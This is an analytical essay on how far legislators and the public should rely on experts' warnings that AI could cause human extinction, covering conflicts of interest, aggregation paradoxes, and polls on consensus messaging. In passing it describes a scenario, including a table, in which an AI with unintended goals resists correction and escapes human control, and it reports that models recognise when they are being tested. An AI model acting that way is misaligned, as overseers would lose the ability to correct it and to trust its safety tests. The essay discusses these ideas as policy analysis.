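People who call the danger imaginary have interests too. Stephen Messer, who co-founded a company that sells AI software to sales teams, writes in Fortune that everyone selling a story of doom "is selling you something" (*The death of humanity*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. A government that took extinction risk seriously might limit sales of those chips.

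Suppose a chip seller would play down the danger with a probability of 0.95 if AI were safe and 0.85 if it were not. Because he would say much the same in either case, his reassurance is about as weak as evidence as the warning from an insider with shares to promote. It should lower a layperson's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 9. He may be entirely sincere, as the insiders may be, and he may be right.

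Michael's remarks also deserve less weight. He has led the Pentagon's efforts to speed up the military's use of AI and helped lead its negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted extra safeguards on how the armed forces used its models. The talks collapsed earlier in 2026. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, and the company sued. An official involved in that dispute would probably have dismissed a warning from an Anthropic researcher however good it was.

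LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving its AI models away, a strategy that strict rules on releasing models would have hurt. He left in late 2025 to found a company developing a different kind of AI, so he now also gains if people think today's language models are a dead end. However, he held his views on extinction before founding that company, just as Amodei held his before co-founding Anthropic.

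A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence, whichever side it helps. Suppose Huang had a 15% chance of warning of extinction if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it were not. A warning from him would then triple the odds that the danger was real, while his reassurances would barely change them. Dinaburg, who works for a company that sells security expertise, gave a small example. He recommended better security, as one would expect, but he also readily admitted that alignment looks much harder than what he does.

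## What expert concern leaves unexplained

A legislator may decide that the insiders are sincere and well informed, and accept that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. She would then be frightened but have no idea what to do. Victoria Derbyshire was in much the same position on 9 September 2026, when Hinton told her on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". According to Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, she could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked what such claims were based on, and thinks they assumed that the people making the technology must know best.

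Even a legislator who shares that assumption doesn't know how the catastrophe would happen or what it depends on, such as whether today's AI could cause it or only a system smarter than humans. She also doesn't know what evidence would lower the estimate, or which safeguards would help most.

The answers depend on which catastrophe the experts have in mind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main pathways to extinction. The first is accident or misuse, especially with biological or chemical weapons, and it doesn't require an AI that matches people at everything. The paper cites researchers who had a drug-design AI generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Language models might also help amateurs make a pathogen, and gene synthesis keeps getting cheaper.

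The second pathway usually does require one. This is the familiar argument that a system with the wrong goals would resist correction, and that by then it would have improved its own intelligence until it could outwit us.

The table sets the legislator's questions against both pathways. The answers in its last two rows are only examples.

| Question | People misuse AI to make a pathogen | AI pursues goals of its own |
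|---|---|---|
| How would it happen? | A small group gets expert help to design and release it | A system resists correction and escapes human control |
| What does it depend on? | AI's knowledge of biology, and access to gene synthesis | Very capable AI with goals its developers did not intend |
| What would lower the estimate? | Trials in which amateurs with AI help still fail in the laboratory | A reliable way to check what a capable system is aiming at |
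| Which safeguard would help? | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Limits on what systems may do without human approval |

A 10 per cent figure is compatible with either column. Suppose DNA screening would prevent three quarters of the engineered pandemics that could kill everyone. Screening would cut the total risk to 4 per cent if these pandemics account for 8 of the 10 percentage points, but only to 8.5 per cent if they account for 2. The legislator can't tell which reduction to expect without knowing how the 10 points are divided among causes.

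Even a fully stated argument may leave part of her first question open. The second pathway, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, ends with humans unable to regain control, which does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. Marcus complains that even if the machines are superintelligent and want to take over, someone still has to work out how that leads to the annihilation of the whole species. The best attempt he has seen is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of this step weak.

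People who fear superintelligence often answer sceptics by pointing out that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing a single move. But everyone knows that winning moves exist in chess, whereas the sceptic is asking, in part, whether a superintelligence would have any way to kill eight billion scattered people.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

A legislator who asks signatories for their reasons may find that they have different ones, or don't even share the same conclusion. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security specialist, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Within days he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don’t think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explains that he took the sentence to group AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously without panicking. He admits that he should have paid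 more attention to the word "extinction" and says he should learn not to sign group statements.

He may be an unusual case, but something similar happened with the pause letter of March 2023. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of its early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Some worried about disinformation, others about fraud, jobs or people's attachment to chatbots. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line", though outsiders would have counted him as a supporter of the whole text. The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. A long letter also gives people more to disagree with than a 22-word sentence does.

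Signatories can also agree completely on the conclusion but reject one another's reasons for it. For example, an AI researcher, a military analyst and a biologist might all sign a warning that AI could cause human extinction. The researcher fears systems that seek power, and thinks pandemics and wars always leave survivors. The analyst fears only a war that AI starts or escalates. The biologist fears a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help, and thinks the other two dangers are fantasies.

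| | Power-seeking AI | Engineered pandemic | War | AI could cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Biologist | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military analyst | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three experts think AI could wipe us out, but only one of them accepts any given account of how it could happen, and the other two reject it. A campaigner and a sceptic can therefore both truthfully cite the same experts in support.

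*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) analyses the reverse of this case. Three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the purchase, although a majority accepts each one. Unlike the employees, the three experts need only one of their premises to be true, but List and Pettit point out that the paradox also arises with this kind of reasoning.

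They also prove more generally that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions can always combine the judgements of rational individuals into a rational collective set. Even with better polling, a group would still have to choose between letting its votes on the premises decide the conclusion and letting the vote on the conclusion stand while giving up on a coherent set of reasons.

List and Pettit deal with yes-or-no judgements, whereas AI experts often give probabilities. Averages of probabilities stay consistent. If each of the three experts gives 5 per cent to their own route and zero to the others, the average is about 1.7 per cent for each route, and the three averages add up to 5 per cent. Medians can be inconsistent, as majority votes can. In this example, the median is zero for every route but 5 per cent for extinction. The best-known figures from Grace's surveys are medians, so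 they could in principle hide a pattern like this one.

Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, called agreement for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring in foreign goods and methods that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life, and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing anything important. If the first group's forecast is right, the second group should oppose the bridge. Mongin concludes that an organisation with money to build the bridge should not count the unanimous support as a reason to build it. The support isn't a reason against building it either. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives another example, in which two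 sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin wrote mainly about preferences, and his conclusion only partly applies to warnings. If the biologist is right about pandemics, AI could cause extinction, whatever her colleagues think of her reasons. But his conclusion applies fully when the legislator asks what to do. The AI researcher wants limits on autonomous systems, the biologist wants DNA screening, and the analyst wants AI kept away from nuclear weapons. The legislator then has three bills, each supported by one expert and opposed by the other two.

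In another of Mongin's examples, an observer should believe the opposite of what everyone says. Two people each privately draw a ball from an urn in which 5 per cent of the balls are white, then put it back. The observer asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is probably even, meaning zero or two. Anyone who drew white says no, because the other person probably drew black. If both say no, the observer can work out that both drew white. The number is therefore two, which is certainly even, although both people thought an even number improbable.

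The heads of two AI companies could both warn that a reckless race is likely, each because he would gladly slow down but is sure his rival would not. Anyone who heard both reasons could tell them that they might avoid the race, but someone who saw only their signatures on a warning would think a race more likely.

Conflicting reasons do not always weaken a shared conclusion. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that a unanimous verdict has great force when people are deciding in their own interest, but little when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. Passengers who all want to get off a boat should do so, even if half fear a leak and half fear a storm. A legislator deciding whether to restrict other people's work is more like a judge than a passenger.

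### When separate reasons add up

A campaigner might answer that three possible causes of extinction are worse than one, and that a conclusion is more secure when people reach it by different routes. The second point is often true in science. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a given quantity of matter by several unrelated methods. The results roughly agreed, which would have been very unlikely if molecules did not exist. But Perrin's methods all supported the same claim, and accepting one did not require rejecting another.

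A lot depends on whether the three signatories have rejected each other's fears or merely have nothing to say about them. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of likelihood ratios, that an expert's warning triples the odds of a danger and an expert's reassurance halves them. Suppose also that a listener starts by giving each of the three routes a 1 per cent chance and treats them as unrelated, which makes the chance of extinction about 3 per cent.

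If each expert warns of one route and says nothing about the other two, the odds of every route triple, and the listener's total probability of extinction rises to about 8.6 per cent. If each expert instead rejects the other two routes, every route gets one warning and two reassurances. Its odds are multiplied by 3 × ½ × ½, or ¾, and the total falls to about 2.2 per cent. A listener who saw only the signatures, and took them for three independent warnings of extinction in general, would multiply the odds of extinction by 27 and end up at about 45 per cent.

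The campaigner's reply is therefore good if the experts haven't commented on one another's reasons, or if their rejections of those reasons deserve little weight. The second condition is quite plausible, because a biologist knows more about pandemics than about whether machines will seek power, so her warning about pandemics should count for more than her doubts about machines. The rejections would deserve more weight if all three experts had studied every route with equal care.

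The routes also need to be independent of each other, but all three rely on AI continuing to improve, so they would all become less likely if progress stalled. The fears may also conflict. Someone who fears power-seeking AI expects it to disobey, while someone who fears war may expect it to do exactly what the generals ask. Both could be right about different systems, or about the same system at different times, but a listener can only check this if the experts have stated their assumptions.

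### Knowing that AI is dangerous and understanding why

Trusting an expert can give a person knowledge, but philosophers usually think understanding requires more. For Alison Hills, understanding why something is true means being able to follow someone else's explanation, explain it in your own words, and work out what would follow if the reasons were slightly different. The legislator might know from reliable people that AI is dangerous and still be unable to do any of this.

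Catherine Elgin, another philosopher, stresses that understanding concerns a whole connected subject rather than single facts. She also thinks it can include simplifications that are not strictly true, such as the ideal gas in physics. On her view, a simple account like Linch's four steps could give a novice such as the legislator some understanding of the danger, even though it leaves out nearly everything about how training works.

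The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman describes a similar difference between two proofs in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). By his account, Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the familiar kind, built from roots, solves every equation of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained the result by connecting it with the symmetries of an equation's solutions. A student who knows Abel's theorem can stop looking for a general formula, and Galois's theory also lets her work out which particular equations have solutions of that kind.

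AI changes quickly, so a legislator needs something closer to what Galois provided. Suppose experts say that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power are dangerous, and a new law requires safety tests above that line. Two years later, developers can get the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power. An official who knows only that experts worried about models above the line has no reason to move it. If she also understands that computing power was a rough stand-in for ability, she will see that the line is now too high, and that an enormous model that only forecasts the weather may not need the tests.

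The first official could ask the experts again, but that works only if they are available, there is time to consult them, and they still agree. The three signatories would disagree as soon as they were asked about details. Not every voter needs to understand the danger, but whoever applies the law to cases that nobody foresaw must understand it, and a list of concerned experts doesn't explain it.

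The experts can help by testifying about their reasons. *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (Jones and Schroeter, 2014) defends the view that one person can pass reasons to another by testimony. It discusses moral reasons, but the idea is useful here. When Coxon says that models now recognise when someone is testing them, the legislator has to take his word for it, but she can still reason from it, for instance by asking how far to trust a model's good behaviour in a safety test.

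### Where the testimony has to end

Experts need a basis for their worry other than expert concern. If a legislator cites Bengio and Bengio cites Hinton, Hinton can't justify his own worry by saying that experts are concerned. Under Hardwig's rule, such a chain must end with a person who has the evidence. Even Hinton's published figure, which allows for his colleagues' doubts, starts from his own reasoning.

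The chain has to end in reasons that someone can state, rather than in a hunch. Hospitals can trust a nurse's hunch about an infection because tests later show whether it was right, but hunches about extinction get no such check.

Anyone who relies on the experts' judgement should therefore expect the experts to have reasons, and can fairly be asked what those reasons are. This doesn't show that the reasons are good, or that a novice could judge them.

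### Critics who asked for the reasons

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected in a 2023 Freethink essay that the people who signed that year's statement had offered no concrete scenario for extinction, though he had met many of them and thought well of them. Andrew Ng had much the same reaction in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter to his readers. He respected the scientists who had signed, and wanted a real conversation about realistic risks. Both men could follow a technical argument, so a list of their colleagues' names was unlikely to satisfy them.

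Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the statement came out. They found the phrase "risk from AI" ambiguous. It suggested a rogue machine to them, but they thought a rogue human using AI could do the same damage sooner and was much more likely to. They also asked whether the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out. They guessed that most did not, and instead expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies should come first, and experts should say less about what to worry about and more about what to do.

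Schneier, who had signed the statement, agreed with their guess. The guess is harder to defend now, after Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade and Christiano's warning about the very near term. Their conclusion also needs a premise about how long preparation would take, because a danger 20 years away is urgent if it takes 20 years to prepare for it. The preparation time depends on what the danger is, which the statement doesn't specify.

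Three years later, Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had given the public nothing to act on. She notes that he identified no project to shut down, proposed no law, named no leader who should resign, and produced no emails or screenshots showing executives ignoring a warning sign. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked Forlini what to do about the impending apocalypse, and she thought everyone should be asking the same question.

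She is making two complaints, one about evidence and one about the remedy. Documents would help to prove that the companies had been negligent, but they would not tell her friend what to do. A person who smells gas can raise the alarm without knowing how to mend a boiler, but everyone knows what to do about a gas leak, and there is no such routine for superintelligence. Amodei's essay two days later offered part of a response, including a slower pace and outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

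Klainerman questions one step in the argument, that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses us. He accepts that systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that developers use to train the language model it runs on. But he thinks that people still supply the objectives and the framework, and that nobody has shown a process that sustains itself.

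He compares this with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have made many of the components, but the components have to sustain one another, and a reaction that works alone can fail when another compound is present. He also argues that great scientific advances change the framework itself, and asks what score a machine could have tried to raise in order to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He thinks it is up to those who predict an intelligence explosion to explain how it would produce new concepts at an ever-increasing pace.

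The demand is fair, since the usual argument includes an intelligence explosion and its defenders ought to support that step. But the demand damages the whole case less than Klainerman suggests. AI research could speed up dangerously while people are still directing it, and an engineered pandemic needs no intelligence explosion. His expectation that humans will keep supplying the new ideas is also a forecast, and he wrote it weeks after OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He would answer that solving a famous problem is different from inventing a new theory, and future AI systems could settle the disagreement.

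### Arguments published elsewhere

Defenders of the 2023 statement can reply that it was meant to open discussion and that nobody should expect a whole argument from 22 words. Bostrom, Russell and others have published the arguments at length. Swoboda and colleagues even find that the sceptics have the smaller academic literature, since most of their case appears in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces. Cristianini's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of the statement, but it would be wrong if applied to the field.

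The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If one accident would be a thousand times worse than another, it deserves attention even when it is roughly a thousand times less likely. Someone who refuses to think about extinction until every step has been described is therefore asking for too much. But following this rule also means looking for the ways things could go wrong. Aviation engineers look for the particular bolt or sensor that might fail, because a general sense that flying is dangerous would not help them much.

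The defence works well when the person citing the statement only wants the argument heard and the listener has time to read further before deciding anything. Marcus, for example, read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejected its account of how everyone dies, and said so, which gives them an objection to answer. But the defence fails when a campaigner relies on the experts' names to ask for binding law, as ControlAI's four-sentence statement does, because the listener then has to decide before hearing the argument.

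It also fails if the published argument is not the one the signatories had in mind. A legislator who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* learns why Bostrom is worried, but not why 350 other people signed the 2023 statement. The organisers of the next statement could fix much of this by asking each signatory to name the danger they fear most and one finding that would reassure them. People who disagreed about the details could still sign. However, Schneier might not have signed in 2023 if the organisers had asked these questions.

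## Whether citing experts changes people's minds

More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's four-sentence statement, which suggests that experts' names persuade people. But no similar group of politicians heard an argument without the names, so nobody can tell how much the names contributed.

In September 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran a small comparison of arguments for AI risk, which Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Participants then read one of ten arguments or a control text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

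In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. Excluding the control, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent (presumably percentage points). The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because AI gives people catastrophic tools or makes events move too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival agent, such as a second intelligent species, came next. The argument from expert opinion, that the people best placed to judge often take the risk seriously, came last. Grace found this interesting because expert opinion seemed to her to be the argument people are "constantly pointing at in public" to justify their concern.

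She calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. The samples were also too small for the exact ranking of the arguments to mean much. If the 500 people were spread evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and perhaps 16 of those changed their estimate. Even if those 16 had each tossed a coin to choose between up and down, one direction would have beaten the other by at least four people nearly half the time.

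The control argument is another reason to be cautious about the compellingness ratings. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was third worst at raising estimates of the risk, but its compellingness rating was the third highest. Participants may have been rating how believable the claim about music was. If so, the ratings don't show whether the real arguments persuaded anyone about extinction. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

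Counterarguments affected people's estimates more than anything else did. In the first round, Grace and Young listed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. In later rounds, Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. The expert argument still came last in the main round, where nobody saw a counterargument to it.

### Deferring downwards

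A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested that the expert argument did poorly because its example of what experts believe, 5 per cent, was lower than most respondents' initial estimates. Across the poll, estimates before people read anything had a median of 11 per cent and a mean of 24. Only people who started below 5 per cent had reason to raise their estimates. Someone who gave the experts' figure half the weight would have moved from 11 per cent to 8, or from 24 to 14.5.

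On this explanation, the argument may have worked as intended, since for most of these participants deferring to the experts meant lowering their estimates. The effect would not require much deference. If one person in ten had adopted the 5 per cent figure and everyone else had kept their original estimate, a mean of 24 per cent would have fallen by about 1.9 points.

The likeliest explanation is that participants deferred to the experts, but nobody has confirmed it, and the groups were so small that chance could also account for the result. Some participants may instead have distrusted the experts or resented being told what to think. Unlike the other explanations, deference should have led participants who started below 5 per cent to raise their estimates. Grace and Young published their data, so somebody could check this, though too few participants may have started that low to settle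 the question.

Participants might also have repeated a number they had just read without believing it. Climate researchers have the same worry about studies that tell people 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. In *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, people who then estimated the agreement at exactly 97 per cent reported finding the message more persuasive than other participants did, and they changed their own beliefs slightly more. If they had only been repeating the number, the opposite should have happened. Nobody has run the same check on the 5 per cent figure for AI.

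Anyone who quotes 5 per cent to alarm people should therefore find out how high their audience already thinks the risk is. The figure would shock a legislator who assumed the risk was zero, but slightly reassure a voter who would have said 11 per cent. A campaigner could avoid this by quoting Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, but that is one worried researcher's estimate, while the 5 per cent comes from surveys of thousands. The more representative figure may well be less frightening to an audience like Grace and Young's.

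The same reader doubted that people really believe their high estimates, since the world would look different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, gives this some support. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The voters who called extinction likely may have meant it and thought politicians could do nothing. But Grace and Young also got much lower estimates from people who chose among buttons, two of which covered everything below 5 per cent, than from people who used a slider or typed a number. Like the college graduates who answered in percentages or odds, most of them probably had no definite number in mind.

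If a person said 11 per cent only to express unease, moving to 5 per cent doesn't necessarily mean they care less. They may have learned that informed people have considered the danger and don't dismiss it, and so take the subject more seriously while giving a lower number. Grace and Young could not have detected this with their question. A fair test of García Martínez's method with lawmakers would measure whether seeing the signatories' names makes people more willing to hear the argument.

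### An hour of argument at Harvard

The nearest thing to a test of a full argument took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

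Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, which they also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

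Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, though they accept that two people are very weak evidence.

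A rise of six points is several times the effect of Grace and Young's arguments, even though the audience heard objections. Soares was there to answer them, whereas the counterarguments in Grace and Young's first round went unanswered. A reader of their blog had proposed putting a reply after each counterargument. The Harvard result is consistent with the idea that this would help, but the two audiences were too different for the comparison to establish it.

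People who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was already ten times that of the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey. Part of this gap comes from the question, which told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Some may have felt pressure to raise their estimates after hearing him, even in an anonymous poll. There was no control group, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. The poll also can't separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of his standing, because the audience heard them from the president of a research institute and co-author of a bestseller, at an event that Harvard hosted.

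Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 participants already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, so the talk could do little to increase agreement. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 per cent also endorsed the statement. A campaigner who cites the signatories only to show that extinction risk should be a priority may be telling most listeners something they already accept.

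### Telling people that scientists agree

Psychologists have studied similar appeals to scientific agreement for years, mostly on climate change. The main theory is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden and colleagues tested in 2015. It holds that telling people how many scientists agree raises their estimate of that agreement. The higher estimate then changes their own beliefs, which in turn change their support for action.

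Telling people that scientists agree changes their perception of the consensus much more than it changes their own beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. One exposure to a consensus message raised perceived scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The typical person who saw the message would therefore perceive more agreement than about 71 per cent of those who did not, and would believe the facts more strongly than about 55 per cent of them. If the message had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent.

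Not everyone accepts the gateway model's claim that changing how much people think experts agree changes their own beliefs. Landrum and Slater describe how Dan Kahan challenged the statistical methods behind the model and the conclusions drawn from them. They add that some researchers who tried to extend the work did not reproduce its findings. Most experiments also took place in controlled settings. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the message on people's doorsteps, but with only 158 participants.

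The evidence about backlash is better. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. Some conservatives may resent the consensus message, but they found no evidence that it moves conservatives' beliefs in the opposite direction. This makes resentment a less likely reason that the expert argument failed in Grace and Young's poll, which slightly strengthens the case that people were deferring to the number.

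The climate results may not apply to AI, because climate scientists almost all agree on a fact, and AI researchers have no comparable agreement. A listener who thought that 70 per cent of climate scientists agreed learns that the true figure is 97 per cent, and almost any such correction is upwards. In Grace's 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Hearing this would sharply raise the estimate of a listener who believed the old reassurance that nobody in the field is worried. But a listener who had just read a week of posts by frightened Anthropic staff might have guessed 80 per cent, and would lower their estimate.

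When experts are divided, people who doubt the risk can cite them too. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", citing more than 4,000 researchers. In an experiment described in Dolan (2025), *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, misinformation about climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and their own belief tended to fall with those estimates. An accurate report that AI researchers disagree could plausibly have the same effect.

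People may also draw conclusions about the experts instead of the danger. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people learn about climate scientists, as well as the climate, from a consensus message. Similarly, a listener who finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd may hear that hundreds of AI scientists fear it and decide that AI scientists are less sensible than she had thought. That is not unreasonable, given how unlikely she thinks the danger is.

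However, messages about AI might be more effective than those about climate change. Many Americans settled their views on climate change long ago and have repeatedly heard about the expert consensus. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence has less of an existing opinion to defend, as the newcomers at Harvard perhaps showed.

### Experiments on messages about AI

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to read the same extinction warning with or without the names of experts who endorse it. No such study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) comes closest, but its two experiments tested positive messages about AI instead of warnings. Telling people about scientific consensus raised the agreement they perceived among scientists, which led to more favourable beliefs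 and more hope, and through these to more support for AI research. So the gateway mechanism can work for AI, at least when the message is positive. Warnings of extinction may work differently, because fear gives people a reason to avoid the subject instead of accepting what experts say about it.

Other researchers have varied the danger described in a message instead of who delivers it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. This fits Grace and Young's finding that familiar human failures moved people more than hostile machines did. However, people can fully believe a message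 without being mobilised by it.

A University of Zurich study provides some evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. According to Neuroscience News, respondents worried more about problems such as bias and misinformation than about threats to humanity's existence, and awareness of future risks did not make them less concerned about the present ones. The study doesn't address whether such talk distracts legislators, whose time is more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

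### The polls of autumn 2026

Public concern was high after the insiders' warnings of September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38 per cent of Americans very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

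Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that 73 per cent believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is partly fair, but Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could honestly answer "very concerned". Roser himself warns that small changes in wording can shift answers substantially.

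A poll taken after a warning can't show what people would have said without it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September, taken within a week of Coxon's posts. In that poll, 17 per cent said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented these results as Americans "buying" what AI leaders had told them, which the poll alone can't establish.

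Earlier polls suggest that many people would have given similar answers before the warnings. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 per cent of people polled by Quinnipiac expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year before. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, after the warnings, the figure was 53 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63 per cent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in May. AP-NORC's 64 per cent falls between those two figures, so it doesn't look like the result of a sudden alarm.

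These comparisons also don't rule out that the warnings had an effect. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. Among the rest, 75 per cent said "too quickly", so a careless comparison with AP-NORC would suggest that people had become calmer by September. Two identical polls of AP-NORC's size could easily differ by four points by chance. None of the repeated questions was about extinction, so fear of extinction could have risen sharply while opinions about speed and everyday harm stayed the same.

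Too much else was happening for these polls to isolate the effect of the warnings. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) mentions company leaders' calls for a slowdown, Trump's opposition to one, and disputes over data centres in the midterm campaigns. It quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear is losing his job to self-driving lorries, and who brings up *The Terminator* when he talks about robots killing everyone. He would count as concerned in any of these polls, but he doesn't mention Coxon or Hubinger. To measure the warnings' effect, pollsters would have needed to question the same people before and after 8 September and compare those who had seen the posts with similar people who had not.

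In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. Yet 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans apparently think these leaders are sincere but don't trust them, so a campaigner who quotes Altman or Amodei has to explain why the audience should trust them on this subject.
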